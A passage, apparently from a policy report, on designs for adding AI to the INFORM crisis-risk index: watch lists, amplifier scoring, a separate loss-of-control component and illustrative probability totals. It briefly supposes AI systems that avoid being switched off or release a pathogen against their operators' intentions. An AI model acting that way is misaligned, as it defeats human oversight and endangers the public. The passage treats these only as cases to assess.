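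A watch list is a published list of dangers that the assessor takes seriously but doesn't score. It suits public warning because the assessor can describe loss of control over AI in plain words without inventing a percentage. INFORM already separates early signs of trouble from its main index, in a trial product called INFORM Warning. A danger can stay on a watch list indefinitely, though, so the assessor should state in advance what would move AI into the index, such as an independent finding that leading models can avoid being switched off.

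Scoring AI only inside other hazards helps organisations that already manage those hazards set their budgets. In the example, a defence ministry can see that AI adds one percentage point to nuclear risk, and a health ministry can see that it adds 0.75 points to biological risk. Each can compare that increase with the cost of preventing it. INFORM Climate Change, a separate version of the index that projects how climate change will alter the existing risk of crises, is a precedent. Scoring AI this way avoids double counting and fits the view that AI is mainly an amplifier. However, it leaves out loss of control, and readers of the finished index might not notice AI unless the assessor also published a table of drivers.

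The remaining design gives AI its own component, but only for loss of control. Anyone dividing a budget between AI safety and other work needs a component like this, since the risk counts as zero in an index without it. INFORM's developers faced a similar choice over epidemics. *Incorporating epidemics risk in the INFORM Global Risk Index* describes two versions: a separate epidemic index that left the original model intact, and an enhanced main index with epidemics as an extra hazard. The main index included epidemics by 2024.

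Setting a budget doesn't always require a precise estimate of risk. Suppose that the same amount of money could cut either nuclear risk from 4 to 3.9 per cent or the risk of losing control of AI by a tenth of its current level, and that the two catastrophes would be equally bad. Spending it on AI prevents more harm if the AI risk is above 1 per cent. The spread described earlier gives a 77 per cent chance that it is. The official still needs evidence that the money would cut the AI risk by a tenth, which may be harder to find than an estimate of the risk.

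The component also needs a clear boundary. If a person uses AI to design and release a pathogen, the danger belongs in the biological row. If an AI system releases one against the intentions of the people responsible for the system, the danger belongs in the AI row, and the biological specialists should leave it out of their estimate. This boundary would prevent the overlap that Bridget Williams suspected in the forecasting tournament.

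With that boundary, an assessor can use the last two designs together without double counting. AI's effects on nuclear and biological risk bring the total to 9.5 per cent. Adding loss of control raises the total to 9.9 per cent if its risk is put at 0.5 per cent, and to 18.5 per cent if its risk is put at 10 per cent. The assessor should publish both totals, because giving only one would hide the most important disagreement.
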